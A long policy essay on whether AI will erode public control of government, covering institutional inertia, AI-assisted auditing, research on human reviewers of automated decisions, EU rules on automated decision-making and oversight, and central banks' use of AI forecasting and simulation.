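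Narayanan doesn't think people are guaranteed to stay in charge. He says it would already be dystopian if AI systems came to own and run companies, whether or not they were aligned, and he wants laws and politics to prevent this. His view is therefore partly a programme for keeping people in charge, which a government could fail to carry out. Unlike Narayanan, Davidson argues that handing decisions to a well-aligned AI need not be a loss.

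In their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) worry about governments responding to AI with emergency powers. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet seen, restricts people who didn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. They would rather governments strengthened society's defences through ordinary policymaking, but they admit that the American federal government's slowness to adapt makes emergency measures tempting.

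The same essay concedes that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption, which supports those who fear coups. Kapoor and Narayanan are thinking of hackers and terrorists, but the point should also apply to a small group in a president's office who want to use AI against his opponents, because they don't need to retrain the whole civil service first.

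### What makes authority hard to move

Political scientists developed their own reasons for expecting institutions to last long before anyone worried about AI. American air traffic control illustrates most of these reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of inertia because it still runs on mid-20th-century technology. Between 2016 and 2018 Bill Shuster, who chaired the House of Representatives' transport committee, tried to move it from a federal agency to a private non-profit corporation. Most big airlines supported him, as did President Trump from 2017, but he gave up in February 2018 without a vote of the full House.

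Constitutions are hard to amend, and they limit which government powers an ordinary law can give away. In 1936 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and a majority of miners set working hours for the rest of their industry. Shuster's bill left safety regulation with the government, which lowered the risk of a similar ruling. If the courts had still objected, he would have needed a constitutional amendment. That takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and Americans have passed only 27.

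Many people can also block a change. George Tsebelis, in *Veto Players* (2002), calls anyone with this power a veto player. Air traffic control, for example, can be placed on a scale from 0, where the government runs everything, to 100, where a private company does. If the present system is at 10 and a group of senators who can block the bill would like 15, they will accept only a change that brings the system closer to 15, which means somewhere between 10 and 20. A House that would like 70 can therefore get 20 at most. Adding another veto player can only shrink that range or leave it unchanged.

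Past choices make change harder, an effect that Paul Pierson and others call path dependence. Pilots, airports and manufacturers had spent decades adapting to the existing system. Owners of small planes paid for it mainly through fuel tax, and they fought the plan because they feared that a private corporation would charge them for each flight.

Officials also defend their powers, though not always the officials one would expect. The controllers' union backed Shuster because it hoped for steadier funding. The resistance came from members of Congress who would have lost control of the agency's budget.

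A bill to let an AI company run air traffic control would face the same obstacles, as would probably many other open transfers of public authority. These obstacles give citizens time to organise and force politicians to defend the change in public. But they would protect a bad arrangement just as well once it was in place. If the state had come to depend on a supplier, the supplier would have allies in Congress, and any group able to block a bill could block one to end the arrangement.

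### Using AI to watch the government

AI could even strengthen institutions, because it can speed up the work of people who scrutinise governments as well as those who run them. Auditors, journalists and volunteers already use it to scrutinise governments.

In Brazil, volunteers launched Operação Serenata de Amor in 2016 to check the expenses of members of Congress. Their software, Rosie, read published claims and flagged odd ones, including a deputy's claims for 13 meals in one day. In early 2017 the volunteers sent the lower house more than 600 complaints about over 200 deputies. Some deputies paid money back, but the software could not force them to, and many complaints had no result. Brazil's federal audit court uses a program called Alice to scan public tenders, so that auditors can question a suspicious one before the government signs the contract.

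The Californian news organisation CalMatters runs a database called Digital Democracy, which uses AI to transcribe legislative hearings and suggest stories to reporters. In 2024 CalMatters journalists used the database's voting records to show that Democratic legislators voted "no" less than 1% of the time. Members often let a bill die by not voting, which made it hard for constituents to hold them responsible.

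Software for this kind of work doesn't have to be very accurate. Suppose an auditor has time to check 1,000 of 100,000 invoices, and 1% of all invoices are fraudulent. A random check will find about ten frauds. If a program picks the 1,000 and is right only one time in five, she finds 200. Its 800 mistakes take up some of her time and annoy some honest suppliers, but nobody is sent to prison on the program's output alone. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue that even an unreliable chatbot can be good at catching errors when doctors ask it for a second opinion.

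Public services can also gain from AI if governments adopt it at the right pace. New York City's chatbot told businesses to break the law, evidently because the city hadn't tested it properly. But Narayanan and Kapoor point out that moving too slowly also does harm. People who can't understand tax or welfare rules already ask private chatbots about them, which shifts a government function to companies that are less accountable for their answers.

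Scrutiny depends on access to records, though. Rosie worked because Brazil published the claims, but outsiders can't audit a benefits system whose records are secret. More scrutiny can also produce more conflict instead of better government. Narayanan notes that AI has made it easier to file lawsuits. If citizens use it to challenge ten times as many decisions and agencies use it to defend them, a court with the same number of judges will fall further behind.

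### Losing control without losing authority

The obstacles that stopped Shuster apply only when somebody asks for authority. They would not stop the agency from buying software that recommends which plane should land next. Congress wouldn't have to vote, the controllers would keep their jobs and legal powers, and the software might well make flying safer. But if the controllers came to follow its recommendations every time, they would lose effective control while keeping their formal authority, like Aghion and Tirole's overloaded superior.

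Narayanan's comparison of people supervising AI to a crane operator is reassuring because the operator can see the load and knows where it should go. A minister who asks an AI system to propose a budget, estimate its effects and draft the defence of it has no such direct view of what the system is doing. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Narayanan himself seems to expect AI to take over most of the decisions of someone like Apple's Tim Cook. It also raises the question of what people would have left to do if machines took over mental work as well as physical work. Narayanan answers that people would specify what they want and supervise the result. That would preserve political control only if they could still tell a good result from a bad one, and experiments on automation bias give some reason to doubt that they could.

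Slow institutions may also be slow to catch errors. Suppose an agency's auditors report once a year, and a software update makes the agency wrongly refuse 2% of claims. On average the auditors will find out after six months. An office that decides 100 claims a day will have wrongly refused about 360 by then, and one that uses AI to decide 1,000 a day about 3,600. If the supplier updates the software every three months, the auditors may also be reporting on a version no longer in use. Narayanan and Kapoor call this mismatch in speed the pacing problem and admit that it exists even if adoption doesn't speed up. By November 2026 they and Bommasani were calling institutions a source of stability, but one that needs "serious reforms".

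### Is adoption outrunning the forecast?

Some critics deny that earlier technologies are any guide to AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that if AI advances as much as he expects, nobody can treat it as normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. These critics are arguing about future systems. It is easier to check whether people are already adopting AI faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected.

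In 2025, people who held this view had good reason to doubt headlines about AI adoption. By August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on a given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but often just to transcribe their notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

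Businesses and governments have moved faster than those doctors. The US Census Bureau's survey found that fewer than 4% of firms used AI in autumn 2023 and almost 10% did in August 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, counted 571 uses of AI at 11 agencies in 2023 and 1,110 a year later. Uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282. These totals don't show how much the uses matter, since a tool that summarises emails counts the same as one that flags people for investigation.

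The figures for 2026 are harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing at an annualised rate of 8,400%, or about 45% a month, and that its model Claude wrote 80% of the company's code. That growth can't last, since it would take the company's revenue past the world's GDP in 2028. But revenue is better evidence than a count of users, because Narayanan and Kapoor ask how intensively people use AI, and customers who pay for each token pay more when they use it more.

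Yet the historian of technology Lee Vinsel, looking at adoption in the same year, found it so ordinary that it was boring (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026). Narayanan said in July that there was still a huge gap between what people in most occupations could do with AI and what they did with it. He accepts that programmers have adopted it especially quickly. Programming is also where mistakes are easiest to catch, because a computer can run the tests. So adoption has probably been faster than forecast in software, while the forecast for courts, tax offices and benefits agencies hasn't yet failed.

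Almost any adoption figure can be made to fit this theory. Slow adoption confirms it, and its defenders can dismiss fast adoption as mere access, or as use in tasks that don't matter. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay does propose tracking the speed of adoption in consequential tasks, and reports no sign of rapid adoption there, even without regulation. Narayanan's keynote makes a more specific claim, that an AI agent can for now be general-purpose, automated or used where the stakes are high, but only two of the three at once.

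A government could disprove this view by letting a general-purpose model decide asylum or disability claims with nobody reviewing each case. If the model decided them reliably, the technical barrier would be gone. If it decided them badly and the government kept it anyway, that would be stronger evidence against the view, which holds that institutions reject systems that fail. The United Arab Emirates plans to give AI agents half of federal operations within two years, which could supply such a case by 2028 if that half includes decisions like these.

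Researchers could also repeat the catalogue of 50 uses. If most of the decisions it covers depended on modern AI by 2030, after decades of relying on simple statistics, the speed limits would have failed where they should be strongest. But researchers would have to look beyond the systems that agencies officially buy. The British social worker who asked Copilot to summarise an assessment was using a general-purpose assistant in a high-stakes case, and an inventory of decision-making software would probably have missed this.

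## Whether human reviewers control automated decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on people noticing when a system has gone wrong and being able to do something about it. Governments that automate decisions often simply promise that a person will make the final one. Researchers have tested how well this works with judges, social workers and doctors. They found that people overrule software fairly often, contrary to the usual worry, but that many are bad at judging when to do so.

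### Approving, monitoring and setting rules

Suppose a city uses software to decide applications for disabled parking permits. An official who approves each decision reads the application and the software's proposal before signing. She can correct a mistake in an individual case if she notices it. An official who monitors the system lets decisions go out unsigned, watches the totals and can suspend the system. He will miss a single wrongful refusal, but he may notice that refusals of people with epilepsy doubled last week, which someone reading files one at a time probably wouldn't. An official who sets rules in advance sees no applications, but decides which conditions qualify, how many wrongful refusals the city will tolerate and which cases the software must pass to a person.

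Approving individual decisions gives the city instrument control, while setting the rules gives it goal control. A city can have a lot of one and little of the other. For example, if the supplier chose the software's threshold for refusing an application, an official who signs 40 permits a day has a say over those permits but not over the policy.

Monitoring doesn't come naturally to people. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) says overseers are expected to detect malfunctions and flag outputs that are inaccurate or threaten fundamental rights. But in workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most people asked to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests began regrading the tests by hand, which loses the time the software was supposed to save. Participants also proposed an approach closer to monitoring, in which they would check only the tests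 the system was most likely to get wrong, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers.

### Judges who overrule the software

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of automation bias: acting on a system's wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. The evidence from American judges mostly suggests that they are not prone to either, although critics of AI in court fear both.

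Many American courts give judges a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and find no sign that judges lean on these scores too heavily. In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, the court followed the score's recommendations 70% of the time but made no fewer mistakes than it did without them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, add that replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions on cash bail worse. This is encouraging for human judgment, except that the trial evaluated only one judge, as Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?*

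Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large American city and reached a much less favorable result. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, but defendants are assigned to judges more or less at random, so the study uses the records of lenient judges to estimate how the people jailed by strict ones would have behaved. It then compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants, so that no judge looks bad merely for being lenient.

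The judges' overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than a coin toss. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and seem to have made better use of facts it didn't have, such as a defendant's mental health or lack of money. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address and jailed more low-risk defendants after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime.

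The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so they can't defend their overrides as serving some other purpose. They had control in the sense that they could refuse the machine's advice, but most of them made worse decisions by doing so.

Advice can also sway a judge who doesn't believe it. Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with cases in which they didn't. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that the recommendation makes a mistake less risky for the judge, who can point to it if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, teaching judges to be sceptical of software won't help much, because they are responding to the risk of blame.

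### Social workers who did better with a score

The best evidence for human review comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills studied an American county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The teams have only minutes for each family and send an investigator to about 30% of them. In a trial with a sample of 4,681, the researchers randomly selected families for whom the teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. The teams looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions, and they did not have to follow it.

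Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The teams didn't simply pick the cases with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that with a score, they didn't have to search through a family's history and could give more attention to recent changes. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams also did better than the algorithm would have alone, but the law didn't allow them to test an algorithm without people.

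*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child protection hotline where a technical fault had given some families the wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

The social workers had several advantages over the judges. They had information that the score lacked, knew what went into the score, and discussed each case with colleagues. Grimon and Mills think the group discussion may have been crucial, but they didn't test it separately.

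### When the adviser is a chatbot

Advice from a language model comes with reasons in fluent prose, which could make it harder to resist when it is wrong than a risk score that is only a number.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The others saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers had chosen which suggestions would be wrong. Caseworkers who saw nearly all correct suggestions got 76% right. But on the easier questions, which the control group answered best, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds.

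The same caseworkers also rejected a lot of good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got 35% of the hard questions wrong. Those whose chatbot was right 80–93% of the time scored 73%, so they would have scored higher by copying its answers. They trusted the chatbot too much on some questions and too little on others, probably because they couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

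Doctors had similar trouble in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). When a doctor's own answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65% of the time. Doctors resisted the wrong advice 92% of the time when it came without a citation, but only 35% of the time when it came with one. Citations also made them more willing to accept correct advice. There were few such cases, so the margin of error is wide (51% to 78% for the overall figure), but the gap between 92% and 35% is large. Requiring AI to cite its sources may therefore make reviewers more trusting without making them better at reviewing, unless they have time to open the sources.

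Older experiments found even larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. Its suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, to win the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' fell from 82% to 46%. By contrast, in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), West Point cadets followed wrong advice on easy identification tasks only 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. This is mildly encouraging because cadets may one day review targets in war, but a survey task is very different from combat.

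These results vary too much to give a government a single rate of automation bias to plan around. Most of the controlled studies also use artificial tasks, a weakness that *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out. The effect may be weaker in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors' notes looked much the same whether or not a chatbot had interviewed the patient first, so the doctors don't seem to have copied its assessments.

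*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the largest experiment with judges and language models. It randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to different combinations of training and access to JudgeGPT, an assistant built for their courts. In a district with a typical share of judges who got both the assistant and training in how to use it, courts resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. The training steered judges away from open-ended legal questions and towards polishing and summarising text, where mistakes are easier to spot. These results are a good reason to train judges, but they don't show how many of JudgeGPT's errors the judges caught. The fall in appeals doesn't show this either, because litigants won't appeal against errors they don't notice.

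### How review can add errors

Human review can add more errors than it removes. Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. Officials then review every decision. They correct 30% of the errors, or 60, but they also wrongly overturn 5% of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 490. The number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 630, and the error rate from 2% to 6.3%.

If the system is wrong in a share e of cases, and reviewers catch a share c of its errors and wrongly overturn a share w of its correct decisions, review reduces the number of errors only if

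c × e > w × (1 − e).

Even if the reviewers in this example caught all 200 errors, they would make the office's decisions less accurate overall, because they would still spoil 490 correct ones. To fix more decisions than they spoil while catching errors at their current rate, they would have to wrongly overturn fewer than about 0.6% of correct decisions, instead of 5%. Requiring a second reviewer to agree before any change would help, but if the two judged independently, they would still spoil about 25 correct decisions while fixing only 18 errors.

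The same reviewers would also do more good than harm if the software were less accurate, with errors in more than one case in seven. So an upgrade to the software can make useful officials harmful, even if they review cases the same way as before.

A more practical remedy is to choose which cases the reviewers see. Suppose the office can identify 500 doubtful cases that contain 120 of the 200 errors. The same reviewers would correct 36 of those errors and wrongly overturn 19 correct decisions, leaving 183 errors in total. An appeals process does some of this sorting without extra work by the office, since people with a good case are more likely to complain, though the most vulnerable often don't.

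Some errors also do more harm than others. If all 10,000 decisions are refusals of a benefit, each wrongful refusal that a reviewer corrects helps someone who was entitled to the money, and each correct refusal that a reviewer overturns pays someone who wasn't. The review is then worth having if a wrongful refusal is more than about eight times as bad as a wrongful payment. Someone thinking about eviction may well believe it is, while a finance ministry may not, and choosing between those views is a political decision.

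The 60 errors that reviewers catch can be more useful for finding faults in the system than for correcting individual cases. If the office uses them to find and repair a fault that causes half of all errors, the next 10,000 cases will contain 100 errors instead of 200. The office could also find the fault by checking a sample of decisions, without letting reviewers overturn any. When reviewers approve decisions one by one, most of this information is lost unless someone collects it.

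These numbers are invented, and an office would have to measure its own. But the bail judges show that harmful overrides do happen.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when the reviewers themselves do none. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveys 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made entirely by machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". He thinks they all assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and he says the evidence is against this.

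He also argues that an agency can buy a controversial system more easily if it promises that a person will check the system's decisions. This promise creates a false sense of security, which discourages people from asking whether the agency should use the system at all. When the system fails, the supplier and the agency can blame the official who approved the decision. Human review helps even less when the policy itself is at fault. Australia's Robodebt scheme used an unlawful method to calculate welfare debts, so a clerk who checked that the software had applied the method correctly would have found nothing wrong.

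Green proposes replacing human oversight with "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and produce evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the plan and reject it.

In Grimon and Mills's trial, people and an algorithm did better together than either probably would have alone. This result is the obvious reply to Green's pessimism, and it counts against any general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. But Green could welcome the trial, since it is the sort of evidence he wants agencies to produce.

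Another reply is that Green defines human oversight too narrowly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as effective only if it reduces harm, including harm from human intervention, and says it can be spread over several people, levels of management and organisations. This definition makes an auditor or a legislative committee part of human oversight, which resolves much of the disagreement with Green. Because it includes harm from human intervention, the 490 spoiled decisions would also count against the review.

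Green's remedy could also legitimise bad systems. Few voters will read a technical justification for benefits software, and a legislature can approve a poor system as easily as an official can. An agency might also follow only half of his advice, dropping its reviewers without seeking public approval. Still, Green argues convincingly that an agency that relies on human review to make a system safe should have to show that the review works.

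### What European law requires

Article 22(1) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule easily by telling someone to sign off on automated decisions.

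The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, known as the SCHUFA case after the German agency that scores people's creditworthiness for banks. The case was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The Court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score on which a lender "draws strongly". Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the Court read Article 22(1) as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they don't know it exists.

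The Court based its ruling on who actually makes a decision rather than who has the formal authority to make it, a distinction Aghion and Tirole also drew. Under the ruling, a decision is still automated if a bank clerk nearly always follows the score. But the Court didn't say how often the clerk would have to depart from the score for the decision to count as human. A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, because a careful clerk would usually follow a good score too. An office worried about the ruling could have its reviewers overturn more decisions to make them look more independent, and that could be how it ends up making 490 decisions worse.

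Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Many state uses count as high-risk, including deciding who gets benefits and some uses in policing, border control and the courts. Under a separate article, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

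These rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. Cooley (2026) reports that this law came into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including those above. The date for AI built into products is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope (2026).

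When Article 14 does apply, it will be open to part of Green's objection. It requires that a person be able to catch and correct errors, which a supplier could meet with a clear screen and a stop button. Meeting the requirement doesn't show that officials actually catch any errors, which an agency can learn only by measuring.

### What makes review work

Reviewers need time, but Green told the Financial Times that they are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Hindi 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). An official with 200 files in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which time pressure made people rely more on a machine's advice. But the child protection teams had only minutes per family and did well, so extra time probably matters less than what reviewers know.

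Human reviewers most need information that the software doesn't have. The best bail judges and the social workers had it, while caseworkers given a multiple-choice question and a chatbot's answer had only their memory of the rules. Showing reviewers more of the software's working is a weaker substitute. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that set out an AI agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate. A benefits official would probably gain more from phoning the claimant.

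Reviewers need authority that matches the kind of review they do. Those who approve cases must be able to reject a decision without asking the supplier to change the software. A reviewer who monitors the system must be able to stop it, so in practice the office needs another way to process claims while it is off. Los Angeles had no such fallback when it wanted to drop its housing questionnaire.

Incentives are the condition governments are most likely to neglect, because they do not appear on an organisation chart. If an official has to write a justification each time she disagrees with the software, and nobody ever asks why she agreed, she will learn to agree. Holding her accountable for the outcome whether she agrees or disagrees would be fairer, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites evidence that social accountability reduces automation bias. An agency would then need to record how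 often each reviewer misses the software's errors and how often she overrides its correct decisions. The results might be unwelcome. A city that took the bail study at face value would let only about one judge in ten overrule the algorithm, and the others would probably object.

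## Money: central banks, markets and private currencies

In most democracies, unelected officials already set the interest rate. Voters tolerate this because their representatives set the goals the rate must serve and can change the arrangement. AI could weaken public control from inside the central bank by shaping what its committee believes about the economy. It could also do so from outside, through markets that move faster than officials can, private currencies, and software that sets prices and grants loans.

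### Independence that politicians can withdraw

Central banks became independent because governments had misused them. Schnabel (2026), an official at the European Central Bank (ECB), recalled in a March speech that many central banks put growth and jobs first in the 1960s and 1970s, and that inflation then rose sharply. A government facing an election is tempted to keep interest rates low, because the boom comes first and the inflation often arrives after the vote. Giving the decision to officials with long terms removes that temptation.

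In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior is worse off when her subordinate's interests differ from hers. But legislators want a central banker who doesn't share ministers' election-year aims.

Politicians can take the power back, though this is harder in some places than others. The British Treasury can direct the Bank of England for a short time in an emergency. The US Congress could change the Federal Reserve's mandate by ordinary law, although the Fed chose its own 2% inflation target. The ECB's independence rests on EU treaties, so all 27 member states would have to agree to weaken it. In all three places, politicians also choose many of the people who vote on interest rates.

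### What a formula can decide

The economist John Taylor proposed a simple formula for the interest rate in 1993:

i = π + 0.5y + 0.5(π − 2) + 2.

Here i is the central bank's interest rate, π is inflation, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below what the economy can sustain. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. The 2 at the end is the neutral rate, which is the interest rate, minus inflation, that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

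With inflation of 4%, a target of 2% and no output gap, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 4 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 7%. If politicians raise the target to 3%, the rate falls to 6.5%. A computer could run this calculation every morning while politicians still chose the target, so automating the interest rate would not by itself end political control of money.

The goal can slip away through the other numbers, though. The two weights of 0.5 determine how hard the bank fights inflation when that costs jobs, which is a political choice. The neutral rate looks purely technical, but nobody can observe it, so somebody has to estimate it. Say the formula assumes 2% when the truth is 1%. With no output gap, inflation stays steady only if the interest rate minus inflation equals the true neutral rate:

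2 + 0.5(π − 2) = 1, so π = 0.

The economy ends up with no inflation, although the legislature asked for 2%. A one-point error in an estimate has moved inflation by two points without a vote. A real central bank would notice that it kept missing its target and revise the estimate. That safeguard works as long as people at the bank, rather than the same software, compare results with the goal.

### AI near the interest-rate decision

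No big central bank lets AI set its interest rate. Kihara reported for Reuters in September 2025 that few central banks seemed ready to do so, although a growing number used AI to streamline their work. The most consequential use so far is probably forecasting. *Navigating uncertain times with the help of artificial intelligence* (Arce, Klieber and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has helped the ECB prepare its decisions since the end of 2022.

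The model is a quantile regression forest, a collection of many decision trees that each sort past periods by questions such as whether wages were rising quickly. To make a forecast, the forest finds the past periods most like the present one and uses the range of inflation that followed. It draws on 60 indicators, far more than most standard models can handle. For two quarters of 2025, the model's range lay mostly or entirely above the official projections, and core inflation was 0.2 percentage points higher than projected. This was a useful warning, but two quarters don't prove much and the ECB was assessing its own tool.

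The Czech National Bank has built a similar forest. Its governor, Aleš Michl, helped develop it and presented it in *Governor's Lecture at MIT* (2026). Blaha, Botka and colleagues report in *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* that it beats simpler ways of combining a range of forecasts into one. The bank also tested how well OpenAI's and Grok's language models could have forecast Czech inflation a year ahead between 2019 and 2024. They did worse, and the bank concluded that they couldn't yet replace its usual methods, according to Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI's limits as inflation forecasting tool*.

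Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated the whole Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. They gave 12 copies of a language model the members' biographies, past views and recent speeches. The simulated members read the economic data available at the time, discussed it in two rounds and voted on a rate that the simulated chair proposed. Across 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026, the simulated rate differed from the real one by an average of 0.08 percentage points.

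That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the Fed usually leaves rates alone, and predicting no change every time would have missed by an average of 0.13 points. The simulation's advantage is clearer at the 74 meetings where the Fed did change rates. Its average error there was 0.13 points, compared with 0.37 for predicting no change and 0.35 for a version of the Taylor rule. However, the simulation starts each meeting with the Fed's actual previous statement, which often hints at the next step. Memorization doesn't seem to explain the results, since the errors were about as small at the 22 meetings held after the model's training data ended.

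The simulated committee did worst when the stakes were highest. In March 2020, as the pandemic hit, the Fed cut its rate by a full point to nearly zero, but the simulated committee stopped at 0.78%. In 2022 it kept voting for half-point rises while the Fed was raising rates by three-quarters of a point. Other simulations have had mixed results. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy for 2023 and 2024, a period with only 16 scheduled meetings. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) covers 60 meetings over 25 years, and its best version scored only 0.48 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

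Kazinnik and Sinclair also used their committee to study political pressure. In one experiment the president wanted a rate one point lower and secretly captured the chair, who proposed exactly that. The other members voted it down, and the final rate was 3.80% instead of 3.81%. When the president made the demand in public, the members' own preferences moved about a tenth of the way towards it, though the demand contained no economic news. A public demand for a higher rate had nearly the same effect in the other direction.

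The simulated officials are language models, and real officials may be more or less stubborn. But the result matters if central banks start asking such models for advice, because anyone who can dominate the news could shift that advice slightly. Replacing four of the 12 members had a far larger effect. In a scenario with weak growth and high inflation, the year-end rate differed by 1.68 points depending on whether the new members were historically strict or lenient on inflation. A president with a good simulation could therefore choose nominees by their predicted votes. That would strengthen political control of money and defeat much of the purpose of making the bank independent.

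Central banks still do well on three of the four questions. Politicians set the goal or can change it. The ECB could immediately stop using its forest model and return to its older models. A governor has to personally defend each decision in public.

The weakest part of officials' control is their understanding of how AI shapes their decisions. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) argues that AI can influence a decision without making it, by affecting which risks and scenarios look relevant. For example, a committee might vote freely among three scenarios that software picked from a thousand. Mustacchi wants central banks to be able to reconstruct what a system produced, who reviewed it, whether anybody overrode it and who took responsibility for using it. Central banks could easily start doing this now, while the models are still one input among many. *On the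 use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) predicts that AI will take over increasingly high-level work at financial authorities "by stealth" because it is cheaper and performs better, even where the authorities would prefer to be cautious.

### When markets force a central bank's hand

Markets can leave a central bank with only one option even when it keeps full control of its own decisions. The danger comes from automated systems that act quickly and in similar ways, and the best-known example involved fairly crude software.

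On 6 May 2010 an American fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and began trading them with one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within the hour. A five-second automatic pause on the Chicago futures exchange helped stop the fall. Regulators took nearly five months to publish an explanation. Years later they charged a London trader, saying his fake orders had contributed to the crash.

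The flash crash ended too soon for the Fed to need to do anything, but the Bank of England had to intervene in a crisis in September 2022. Many pension funds had used borrowed money in similar ways, and when government bond prices fell, their lenders demanded cash. The funds sold bonds to raise it, which pushed prices down further. The Bank had just announced that it would start selling bonds to fight inflation. Within a week it was buying them instead, and it bought £19.3 billion in all. AI played no part in this, and the Bank lost control of its policy only briefly. It stopped buying on the date it had promised and began its sales a few weeks late.

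AI could make such episodes faster and larger. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson and Uthemann use game theory to argue that AI amplifies existing market weaknesses, including heavy borrowing and poor information about who owes what. In a crisis, investors who sell early get a better price than those who sell late, so each sale gives other investors more reason to sell. Software that reads the same data and reacts immediately shortens the time between the first sale and the last.

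For example, ten funds might each hold $10 billion of bonds that they will sell if prices fall far enough, while ordinary buyers can absorb $20 billion a day. If the funds use different models and two of them sell each day, buyers can absorb all the bonds in five trading days. If all ten use similar models and sell in the same hour, buyers can absorb only $20 billion of the $100 billion for sale. The central bank can then buy the remaining $80 billion or let the price collapse. It can legally refuse to buy, but refusing might bring down the pension system.

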